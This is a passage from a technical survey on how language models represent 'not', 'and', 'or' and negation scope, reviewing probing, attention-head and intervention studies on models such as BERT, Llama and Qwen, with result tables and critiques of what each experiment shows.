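where the v's are at right angles to one another. The researchers trained the v's to meet three requirements. Adding one should make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, removing it should make the model answer "No" to true ones, and neither change should affect unrelated text much. They then drew 64 random directions from each cone and counted how often removing one turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In Qwen2.5-7B, this succeeded every time, even with a five-dimensional cone. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 100% with two dimensions but fell to 27.1% with five.

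These results show that many directions can control a model's "Yes" or "No", but not that each encodes truth. The training directly rewarded each direction's effect on the answer, so a direction might just push towards "Yes", as the features that Tiwari and colleagues removed seemed to push towards "True". Asking "Is this statement false?" would expose such a direction, because "Yes" would be the wrong answer for a true statement.

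The statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals were also all affirmative, and t_G and t_P can't be told apart on affirmative statements. If the two directions are at right angles, every weighted sum of them with nonnegative weights separates true from false affirmative statements. A two-dimensional cone might therefore be spanned by t_G and t_P. Adding t_P to the vector for "Paris is in Japan" would then push the answer towards "Yes", but adding it to the vector for "Paris is not in France" should leave the answer at "No".

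## Probing "and", "or" and statements that follow from premises

Unlike "not", which acts on one truth value, "and" and "or" combine two. Researchers looked for simple vector operations that do this years before they could study large language models.

### Operators as linear maps

Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, trained a small network to play a communication game, with no language in the training. The network's encoder receives a scene of up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and turns it into a message of 64 numbers. Its decoder receives the message and the unmarked scene and has to pick out the targets.

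Andreas and Klein tested what a message meant by giving the decoder the same message with different scenes. If the decoder picked the objects described by a human phrase such as "all the pieces that are not tan arches", they treated the message and the phrase as equivalent. This gave them pairs of messages f and f′ in which f′ meant "not f", and they fitted one matrix N to bring Nf as close as possible to f′ across all pairs. They also fitted one matrix M for "and" and another for "or", each chosen to bring Mf + Mf′ close to the message for the combination of f and f′. They then applied the matrices to new messages and checked whether the decoder behaved as logic predicts. The baseline, in brackets, predicts that the decoder will accept only objects identical to one of the original targets.

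| Operator | Single objects | Whole scenes | All scenes for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 97% (50%) | 81% (12%) | 45% (3%) |
| Or | 92% (58%) | 54% (9%) | 19% (1%) |
| And | 90% (81%) | 56% (19%) | 37% (1%) |

The 90% figure for "and" is only nine points above the 81% baseline. Andreas and Klein conclude that linear maps approximate "and" and "or" less well than "not". The form of the map may be part of the reason. Because Mf + Mf′ equals M(f + f′), the result can depend only on the sum of the two messages, and the decoder must do any remaining computation.

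The experiment also doesn't show whether the network ever uses these operations. The researchers applied N and M themselves, and the network's encoder produces each message directly from a scene without having to turn one message into the negation of another.

### Truth probes on compound statements

When a compound statement appears in a language model's text, computing its truth value can be useful to the model. Bao and colleagues trained their four kinds of probe on single affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. Scores were notably higher for "and" than for "or" on three of the six topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish–English translations). As with negation, probes tended to do better on more capable models.

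Poulis and colleagues found that probes transferred well to conjunctions of two statements about cities, such as one that places Paris in France and Dortmund in Germany. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even a probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on affirmative, negated and conjoined statements about cities.

Bao and colleagues write that this task requires the model to judge both parts, interpret the operator and apply it. But a probe can get a perfect score even if the model only judges the parts. This could happen if the vector at the end of the statement holds both truth values and the probe's direction averages them.

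| A | B | Average | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every true conjunction scores 1 and every false one scores 0.5 or less. Every true disjunction scores at least 0.5 and every false one scores 0. The AUROC is therefore 1 for each type of statement, even though the score doesn't depend on which operator the statement contains.

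A probe could even do well while ignoring one part of a compound statement. To make half of their compound statements true, Marks and Tegmark set the probability of each part being true to 1/√2 (about 0.71) for "and" statements and 0.29 for "or" statements. With these probabilities, a probe that perfectly detects whether the second part is true but ignores the first has an AUROC of 0.79 on either set. Poulis and colleagues took their conjunctions from Marks and Tegmark, so 0.79 is a more suitable baseline than 0.5 for those conjunctions.

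If X is 1 when exactly one part is true and 0 otherwise, then

A ∧ B = (A + B)/2 − X/2

A ∨ B = (A + B)/2 + X/2.

Only statements with one true and one false part can distinguish a probe that averages the parts' truth values from one that applies the operator. An averaging probe would still have an AUROC of 0.91 on a pool of equal numbers of "and" and "or" statements, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5 on the mixed cases alone.

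A sharper test would compare "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" with the same sentence containing "or". A probe that averages the truth of the two parts gives both sentences the same score, whereas a model that has applied the operator should represent the "and" sentence as false and the "or" sentence as true. A higher score for the "or" sentence wouldn't be enough to show this, since the word "or" might raise every score by the same amount. The test therefore also needs sentences whose parts are both true or both false, where swapping the operator shouldn't change the score.

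Averaging doesn't explain why "or" was harder than "and". In Marks and Tegmark's design the two sets mirror each other, so a noisy averaging probe should do equally well on both. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret. The model may also read "or" as excluding both options. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) points out that people ordinarily read "Would you like coffee or tea?" this way. A model that did the same would treat a disjunction with two true parts as false. Such cases make up 17% of the true disjunctions in Marks and Tegmark's proportions, enough to lower an otherwise perfect AUROC to 0.91. Scoring these cases separately would show whether this happens.

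### Where averaging should fail

Averaging can't solve some of the counting tasks that Poulis and colleagues used, but it does rank "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" correctly. That statement works like a conjunction because it is true only if both cities are in France. Its truth value became readable at about the same depth as a conjunction's, so Poulis and colleagues concluded that the model compares two facts instead of counting.

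With five cities, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" can be false because too few or too many of them are German. The false statements lie on both sides of the true ones, so no single cutoff on an average separates them. Probes trained on two-city lists barely transferred to these statements. Even probes trained and tested on the same kind of list began to do worse at three cities, the shortest list where "exactly 2" no longer means "all".

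Poulis and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of intermediate results the model has to track, and the data fit that explanation as well. Testing probes on statements like "At least 2 of the following cities are in Germany" could help distinguish the two explanations. These statements require just as much counting as "exactly 2" statements, but more German cities always make them more likely to be true, so an average would rank them correctly. If probes handled "at least" much better than "exactly", the difficulty would be that "exactly" statements become false again when the count is too high, rather than the number of intermediate results.

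### How a premise shifts the verdict on a hypothesis

The compound statements above had parts that the model could check against what it learned in training. Inference also has to work when the model can't check the premise. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how premises affect the readings of truth probes, using two data sets:

- Descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis "The children are wet".
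- School science questions. The premises might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during its winter, and the hypothesis that its shortest period of daylight occurs in December.

The researchers labelled each premise "correct" or "incorrect" in the prompt. In other versions, they replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters, or left them out. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses preceded by premises labelled "correct". The table gives average readings from logistic regression probes (a standard linear type) at their most accurate layer in Llama 2 7B. The averages cover only hypotheses that follow from the premise, except in the column without a premise, which covers all hypotheses.

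| Data | Probe's training data | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Hypotheses alone | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Science | With premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Pictures | Hypotheses alone | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pictures | With premises | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Premises moved the readings in the right direction even for probes trained without them. When the premises contradicted the hypothesis, the science readings fell to 0.24 and 0.10.

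But irrelevant text also moved the readings. For the science probe trained only on hypotheses, random characters shifted the reading 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated sentences shifted it 0.90 times as much. Training with premises reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58. The figures ignore the direction of each shift, so irrelevant text may have pushed some readings up and others down, whereas real premises mostly pushed them the right way. Still, a reading that moves this much in response to random characters is a poor measure of how strongly the premises support a conclusion.

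The last column tests "not". If it is incorrect that four children are playing in some water, there is no longer a reason to conclude that the children are wet, so the reading should return to about 0.5 or lower. It nearly did in the science data. In the picture data, one probe's reading stayed at 0.81, and the other's was slightly higher than when the premise was "correct".

According to Schouten and colleagues, a model could reasonably either accept what the prompt asserts or rely on its own assessment of the premise. The second policy would justify ignoring the label "incorrect" in the science data, where the premises are true facts the model may have learned, but not in the picture data, where the model can't see the picture. The readings show the opposite pattern, reflecting the label less in the picture data. This suggests that the readings there partly reflect an association between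 playing in water and being wet, regardless of the label. Training may change the balance between the two policies. In OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version distinguished more sharply in its later layers between premises labelled "correct" and "incorrect".

The researchers also intervened on premises in Llama 2 13B. They shifted the vectors in layers 8 to 14 at the end of a "correct" premise towards "false" along a probe's direction, then read the hypothesis along the same direction. Readings fell for hypotheses that followed from the premise and rose for hypotheses that it contradicted. The model's treatment of the hypothesis therefore depends partly on where the premise lies along the truth direction, as if-elimination would require. But the largest change was about ten percentage points, while adding a premise had moved the average by up to 42 points in the 7B model. If the two models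 are similar, most of a premise's influence comes from something other than its position along this direction. The experiment also doesn't show how the model determines that one statement follows from another. Schouten and colleagues propose probing for that relation directly.

Context can change a truth probe's reading even when it contains no premise to reason from. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answer in a conversation, froze it and tracked its reading after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer that the model kept. The paper also cites an experiment in which two models conversed and one's assertion shifted the other's linear representation of whether a proposition was true. Some of the shifts that Schouten and colleagues measured could likewise be responses to an assertion, without any inference.

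### Whether the readings obey the laws of probability

If a probe's reading is a degree of belief, it should obey the laws of probability across "not", "and" and "or". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make this one of four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. The others are that it is accurate, works the same way across topics and guides what the model does. Coherence in their sense has two parts. The same measurement must work on logical combinations of statements, and the results must fit together. For example, "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same reading with its parts in the other order. For any statements A and B, the readings should also satisfy

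P(¬A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A ∧ B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

P(A ∨ B) ≥ the larger of P(A) and P(B)

P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

Some coherence constraints detect averaging better than others. Suppose a probe gives A a reading of 0.9 and B a reading of 0.3, and gives their average, 0.6, to both "A and B" and "A or B". These readings satisfy P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), since both sides are 1.2, and they stay the same when A and B are swapped. But they violate the inequalities that require the conjunction to get at most 0.3 and the disjunction at least 0.9. A coherence test without these inequalities could therefore pass a probe that ignores the operator entirely.

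The constraint for "not" can hold for an equally uninformative reason. Schouten and colleagues calculate each reading from two versions of the hypothesis, one labelled "correct" (x⁺) and one labelled "incorrect" (x⁻):

p = ½ [1 − p(x⁻) + p(x⁺)].

Exchanging x⁺ and x⁻ in the formula turns p into 1 − p, so the two readings always add up to one, whatever the model's vectors contain.

Even full coherence wouldn't show that a probe is reading belief, and neither does the consistency that CCS rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a representation of "this is true in some particular imaginary world" would also satisfy the constraints, so they also want evidence that the representation is accurate and that the model uses it. A failure is easier to interpret, because a probe that rates "A and B" as more likely than A is not reading a coherent degree of belief, even if it classifies most statements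 correctly.

*OptimismBench* (2026) applied such constraints to the probabilities that models give as answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts on the English test items. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. These models thus seldom make the averaging error in their answers, but that doesn't show whether a truth direction inside them would avoid it.

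*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests the law of total probability,

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given ¬B) × P(¬B).

This resembles or-elimination applied to "B or not B", where one considers each case in turn and then combines the results. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models and was unrelated to how long they reasoned. Persistent incoherence on an item was also a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

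For "if", *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities for two statements and for the conditional linking them could all come from one joint distribution. The paper uses a three-valued truth table in which a conditional with a false first part is neither true nor false. The classical table would instead make "If Al Gore is president, then the president is a Republican" true in 2004. A joint distribution exists exactly when the probabilities satisfy four inequalities. The test covers one pair of statements at a time, so a model could pass it for every pair even if no single distribution fits all its answers.

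None of the probing experiments on language models described here tests for a direction that encodes "or" or "if" itself, comparable to the SAE features that respond to "not". A truth probe classifies a whole statement as true or false, and it could classify "A or B" correctly whether the model represents the operator explicitly, only adds up the parts, or has just learned which sentences sound right.

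## Attention heads and the scope of negation

Most negated statements in the experiments on truth directions resemble "Paris is not in France", where "not" applies to the whole statement. A model can get the polarity of such a statement right just by detecting the word "not". In "The dog that did not bark ate the bone", "not" applies to the barking but not to the eating. A sign-flip network that set polarity to −1 whenever a sentence contained "not" would wrongly treat "ate the bone" as negated.

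The part of a sentence to which a negation applies is its scope. Scope matters even in a sentence with a single verb, such as "Not everyone left". Suppose that Ann and Ben left a party and Cara stayed. With ∀ for "for every guest x", there are two places to put the negation:

¬∀x Left(x): it is false that every guest left.

∀x ¬Left(x): every guest failed to leave.

If some people left and others stayed, "Not everyone left" is true and "Everyone stayed" is false. To interpret the first sentence correctly, a model has to apply "not" to "everyone left" as a whole, rather than to "left" alone. Detecting the word "not" doesn't tell the model which of these it applies to.

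### What a word detector gets wrong

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that separates detecting negation words from tracking their scope. The task is natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If a cowboy fell off a racehorse, he fell off a horse, but not the other way round. Negation reverses the direction of the inference, so "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" implies that he did not fall off a racehorse. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the fall is outside the scope of "not", so the inference keeps its original direction.

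Each of the 1,202 test items comes in six versions. She et al. describe two flawed programs that a model might learn. One reverses the inference whenever the sentence contains exactly one negation word, regardless of scope. The other ignores negation. The table compares these with two real models: InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with its best prompt, and DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, after training on inference data that included sentences with one negation.

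| Negation words in the sentence | Should the inference reverse? | Program that counts words | Program that ignores negation | InstructGPT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Right | Right | 99% | 96% |
| One, out of scope | No | Wrong | Right | 97% | 88% |
| Two, both out of scope | No | Right | Right | 98% | 100% |
| Two, both in scope | No | Right | Right | 89% | 9% |
| One, in scope | Yes | Right | Wrong | 69% | 100% |
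| One in scope, one out | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | 43% | 100% |

Both flawed programs get four of the six versions right, so we can learn little from an overall score of 67%. InstructGPT's errors resemble those of the program that ignores negation. DeBERTa's errors fit a third program, which reverses the inference if at least one negation has scope over the relevant words. This program accounts for scope but never cancels a double negation. DeBERTa perhaps behaves this way because it learned about negation in this task from sentences that each contained only one negation.

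After training on examples of all six versions, DeBERTa scored 100% on each, including with nouns it hadn't seen in training. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports the same scores for RoBERTa-large. Transformers can therefore learn to answer as though they track scope, at least on sentences built from these patterns, but the scores don't show how they do it. She et al. describe two programs that would answer correctly. One records separately whether each negation has scope, and the other counts the negations that do. The researchers propose using interchange interventions to test whether a model implements either program.

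### "Any" and "ever" as a test of scope

Grammar offers a test of scope that doesn't require knowing which statements are true. Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation or something similar nearby. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) gives the example "Bill didn't buy any books that day", which is grammatical, whereas "Bill did buy any books that day" is not. Linguists say the negation licenses "any".

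The negation also has to be in the right place. "The dog that barked has not ever eaten a bone" is grammatical, but "The dog that did not bark has ever eaten a bone" isn't, although both contain "not" before "ever". A model that only detects "not" will accept "ever" in both sentences. Early language models built on LSTMs, recurrent networks that were common before transformers, did something like this. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) reports that two earlier studies found that a negative word in the wrong position made words like "ever" at least as expected as one in the right position. But in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) found that another LSTM appeared to track the scope within which such words may occur. The two findings are compatible, because a network can hold information about scope without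 using it to predict the next word.

The test is limited because conditionals and superlatives also license "any" and "ever", so a model can pass without relying on negation. "Any" also has a use that needs no license, as in "Pick any card". And "any" can appear in only part of the scope of "not". In "Sam did not find the book", the negation covers the whole clause, including "Sam", but replacing "Sam" with "anyone" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

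### Heads that attend to the negation word

If a model uses attention to track the scope of a negation, we might expect some heads to attend from words in that scope to the negation word. Zhao and Bethard (2020) tested this in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?* using BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks and can attend to words on both sides. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

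They treated every head as a classifier. If a head gives its largest attention weight at word i to the negation word, it classifies word i as in scope:

in scope(i) = 1 if the negation word has the largest weight aᵢⱼ among all words j, and 0 otherwise.

They compared these classifications with human annotations of Sherlock Holmes stories. Precision is the share of the words a head classifies as in scope that the annotators also marked as in scope, recall is the share of the annotators' in-scope words that the head identifies, and F1 combines the two.

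| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word attends to the negation word | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
| Every word attends to the word before it | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| Average head in BERT-base | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Best head (layer 8, head 4) | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |

The second row is the best of several fixed-offset baselines, in which a head always attends to a word at the same distance. Its attention doesn't depend on negation, but its precision is high because the word right after "not" is usually in scope. The best head identifies far more of the scope than this baseline does.

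The best head beats the first row by only three points of F1. That row is roughly what a pure detector of "not" would score. Zhao and Bethard regard the baseline as unrealistic because a head isn't given the negation word's position, but a head can find "not" by its content, since keys carry information about the word at each position. The head's precision is better evidence that it tracks scope. About 34% of the words are in scope, and the table's figures imply that the head attends to the negation word from 42% of words inside the scope but only about 7% of words outside it. A pure detector would attend to it at the same rate from both. In a regression that also included distance from the negation word, scope explained far more of this head's attention than distance did. The same head was also the best on a second collection, of product and film reviews, annotated under different rules.

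The best heads in the three other models that Zhao and Bethard examined (BERT-large and two sizes of RoBERTa) had F1 scores of 31 to 41, all below the pure detector's score.

Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to label each word as in or out of scope. They reasoned that if attention to the negation word is how a model represents scope, training on scope should strengthen that attention. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on a task that gave each vocabulary word a fixed, arbitrary label of "in" or "out". BERT-base learned both tasks, reaching an F1 of 92.8 on scope and 95.9% accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

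| Head in BERT-base | F1 before | After training on scope | After the control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.0 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| Layer 8, head 4 | 53.8 | 67.7 | 53.1 |

The largest gains were in layers 6 to 10, and heads that were good at the start did not generally improve more than others. RoBERTa-base also improved more after training on scope than after the control task. The two large models didn't, though they learned to label scope at least as well as BERT-base, with F1 scores above 95. They probably represent scope in some other way. For example, a word might attend to its verb, and the verb to "not", so that no single head links the word to the negation. BERT-base itself labels scope much better than its best head does, so the head can't be the whole mechanism.

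### Whether attention weights explain behaviour

Zhao and Bethard measured where heads attend but didn't switch any of them off, so their results help explain a model's behaviour only if attention weights do. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights generally don't explain behaviour. They studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. One network rated a film review as negative while attending heavily to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights, favouring words like "was", that produced the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

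Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that replacing the weights by hand cuts them off from the parts of the network that compute them. Many sets of weights may give the same output, but the set the network arrived at can still be one explanation among several. They also moved trained weights into a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On a task about diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, this network had an F1 of 0.75 with the trained weights, 0.40 with equal weights, and 0.50 with weights trained to differ from the originals while giving similar outputs. The trained weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. But on some other tasks, the original network did about as well with equal weights, so attention there couldn't explain much.

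*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this dispute concerned simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism. Transformers have many heads in many layers, which makes their attention weights harder to interpret. By layer 8 of BERT, the vector at "not" also contains information from other words, and a head's attention weight doesn't show which part of that vector the head copies. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still described the question as contested.

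Like a successful probe, an attention pattern suggests what a head might do, but an intervention has to test it. Interventions have shown that some attention heads matter for negation in other models. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) identifies a few in layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2, and Zhou and colleagues found others around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. But a head can matter for negation by passing information about "not" to later tokens, without determining what the "not" applies to.

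### Traces of "not" inside and outside its scope

Scope might instead be encoded in the vectors of individual words. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained probes to predict from the vector of one random word whether "not" appeared elsewhere in the sentence. The probes were right 72% to 77% of the time across two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa.

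Kletz and colleagues then compared words inside and outside the scope of "not". In "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", the second "I" and "know anyone here" are inside the scope, while "I see" and "I must leave" are outside. Because words inside the scope tend to be closer to "not", and accuracy fell with distance, they compared words at the same distance and averaged the differences.

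A second set of probes used negative polarity items. The researchers hid a word such as "some" or "any" and trained a probe to predict, from another word's vector, whether the hidden word was the "some" kind or the "any" kind. This tests whether the vectors carry information about "not" across the same span of words that "not" affects grammatically. The table shows how much better the probes did with words inside the scope than with words outside it, in percentage points.

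| Model | Predicting "not" | Predicting "some" or "any" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| BERT-large | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.6 | 8.7 |

All the differences are positive, so distance alone doesn't explain them. But the scope of "not" often coincides with its clause, and a model might mix information more within clauses than across them. To check, Kletz and colleagues trained probes on RoBERTa-large to detect four ordinary words. The advantage of being in the same clause was 5.5 points for "often", 4.7 for "house", 3.3 for "wrote" and 1.1 for "big". For three of the four, it was larger than the 2.6 points for "not". The definition of scope excluded some parts of the clause, so the comparison isn't exact, but it leaves little reason to think the first result is specific to negation. Kletz and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of negation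 scope may be a special case of its knowledge of clause boundaries.

The larger differences for "some" and "any" have no such control. Clause structure could explain these too, because a word in the same clause as both "not" and the hidden word would carry more information about each. Every test sentence also contained "not" followed by an "any" word, so the right answer was always "any". The result shows that probes favoured "any" more often inside the scope, but not that they would predict "some" when "not" was in the wrong place.

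In some sentences, the scope of a negation does not match the boundaries of its clause. In "I don't think anyone left", the "not" in the main clause licenses "anyone" in the clause below it. "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there" can mean that Bob's presence kept Kim away, or that Kim went for some other reason. The two readings have the same clauses but differ in the scope of "not". A probe that separated them in context would be detecting more than clause boundaries.

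These results also can't carry over unchanged to GPT-style models, which read from left to right. Unlike BERT, these models can't include information about a later "not" in the subject's vector, so they have to represent its effect on the subject in the vectors for the words after "not".

### Function vectors for negation and scope

Newer models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which gives researchers another way to look for scope. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) studies GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, and the newer Qwen3-4B. Systematicity is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. For instance, a person who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat".

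The models saw ten solved examples without instructions, then a new sentence from a collection of reviews. In one task, they had to output the negation word. In the other, the negation word was already marked, and they had to identify its scope in one of four formats. For "I do not call customer service often", the model had to copy out the negation and its scope, put brackets around the scope, give the last word of the scope ("often"), or write a string of 0s and 1s marking which tokens are in scope, depending on the format.

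| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope: copy | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope: brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Scope: last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Scope: 0s and 1s | 0% | 0% | 55.7% |

The baseline for the first task always answers "not", and neither model beat it. The scope baselines assume that the scope runs to the end of the sentence. Qwen3-4B clearly beat these baselines in two formats and did much worse than them in the others. A model that had identified the scope should be able to report its last word, so at least part of the difficulty must come from the required output.

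Yanaka and Yamamoto then looked for function vectors. A function vector summarizes a task that a model has picked up from examples, so that adding the vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task without them. To build one, they

1. averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with solved examples,
2. put each head's average into a run without examples and measured how much more probable the correct answer became,
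3. added up the averages for the ten heads with the largest effects.

In symbols, with A for the chosen heads and ā for a head's average output,

v = Σ ā₍ₗ,ⱼ₎ over all heads (l, j) in A, and h′ = h + v.

In both models, the heads with large effects were in the middle to late layers. The researchers compared these vectors with task vectors, which replace the whole residual stream at one token instead of adding to it. They tested only on sentences that the model had handled correctly with ten examples, so a score of 100% would mean that the vector worked as well as the examples.

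The vectors worked for finding the negation word in about 90% of these sentences in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B, rates similar to that of a vector for producing antonyms. Function vectors worked best in the middle layers and task vectors in the late ones. For scope, success ranged from 0% to 50%, and task vectors did better than function vectors. All of the data used "not", "no" or "n't", so the vectors were tested on new sentences but not on new kinds of negation.

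The strong result may mean less than it seems to, because "not" is the right answer in nearly two thirds of cases and a vector that just pushed the output towards "not" would often succeed. Separate scores for "not", "no" and "n't" would show whether the vector makes the model search the sentence. The weak result for scope is also hard to interpret. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that copying out several tokens may be difficult to convey in a vector, or that the models don't grasp scope from the examples. A model could also apply "not" to the right words when it reads a sentence but have no reusable vector for marking them, just as many fluent English speakers would struggle to label scope consistently.

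### Scope tracking or general syntax

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, November 2026) tested how models use negation rather than whether they can label it. The study gave Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini model three assumptions such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and one claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to answer whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. Only one assumption described the same event as the claim. Adding or removing "not" in that assumption moved Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant assumption. In Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15. A model that only detected "not" in the prompt would have shown no such difference.

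Their hypothesis resembles the sign-flip algorithm. Each sentence has a polarity of +1 or −1, and the product of the two polarities gives the answer if the events match. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find parts of the vector at the end of the claim that behaved like these variables. In Qwen3-8B, interchange accuracy was 88% for the claim's polarity, 91% for whether the events match and 99.9% for whether the polarities agree. When they started from a prompt whose events didn't match, replacing both the match and the agreement produced the predicted answer at least 92% of the time, while replacing only one succeeded less than 3% of the time.

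The part of the vector for agreement was fitted only on "did not" but also worked for "never" and "failed to", so it doesn't respond only to one particular wording. But it may just represent the model's decision between "true" and "false", which Doan and colleagues couldn't separate from agreement when the events matched. Values taken from prompts whose events didn't match often changed answers that they should have preserved.

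This is good evidence that the two models keep a negation attached to the right event. But each "not" applied to a whole simple sentence, so sentence boundaries were enough to determine its scope. The study included no sentences like the one about the dog, and it also left out quantifiers. Given that no one visited PlaceA, the answer to whether John did is no, but the study's hypothesis would give "can't be determined".

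Other evidence suggests that negation signals travel through a model much as other grammatical signals do. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) traced how "No" makes "any" more likely after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" in pythia-1b, a small open model. The signal moved to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers and to "landed" in later ones. A signal unrelated to negation, which marks whether "of" needs an object, took a similarly indirect path. "Of" needs one in "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of him", but not when "who" replaces "that" and "him" is dropped. During training, the model first learned to move both signals directly to the end and added intermediate stops later. The sentences never included a negative word in a position where it doesn't permit "any", so the experiment doesn't show whether the model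 checks the scope of negation.

BERT has heads that specialize in grammar more generally. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites earlier studies that found that some heads attend along particular syntactic relations and that attention matches syntax most closely in the middle layers. Zhao and Bethard found their gains in layers 6 to 10 of 12, so those heads may be following syntax in general, with negation as one case. They didn't check whether words in the best head attend in the same way to adverbs that aren't negative, such as "often".

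The evidence therefore favours general syntactic mechanisms over a component dedicated to the scope of negation. These mechanisms would be enough for the truth function of "not" if they link "not" to the right content, because the sign flip can happen afterwards. If a dedicated component exists, switching it off should make a model confuse "The dog that did not bark ate the bone" with "The dog that barked did not eat the bone", but the model should still be able to tell which verb "often" modifies when "often" replaces "not".

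## Interventions on how "not" changes a prediction

Once a model has linked "not" to the right words, it still has to change its prediction. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "amphibian" makes "frog" likely, but the model should predict a word like "dog". Zhou and colleagues consider two ways it could do this. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model makes all animals likely and then lowers the scores of the amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a vector for the whole phrase "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of words such as "mammal".

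Both hypotheses have precedents. In other tasks, researchers had found attention heads that lower the score of whatever token they attend to, while work on MLPs had suggested that these layers mostly raise scores.

### From "not" to the answer

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions, each in four wordings, and paired every negated prompt with an affirmative one that typically has "indeed" in place of "not". They then traced the processing step by step in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which each have 32 layers.

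Information about "not" reaches the last token of the concept it negates early in Llama. By layer 4, a linear classifier trained on the residual stream at the last token of "amphibian" could almost always tell negated prompts from affirmative ones. An attention head that copies information from the preceding words would be enough to explain this.

Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. To find the layers involved, Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention output at the last token, a few layers at a time, with the output from the affirmative prompt. They also used an ablation they call Attention Sink, which lets the last token attend only to itself and the start of the prompt. The last token already gives these two positions 64% to 80% of its attention, so this should disturb the model less than deleting the attention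 output. Both interventions did the most damage around layer 14 in Llama, and Mistral showed a similar pattern.

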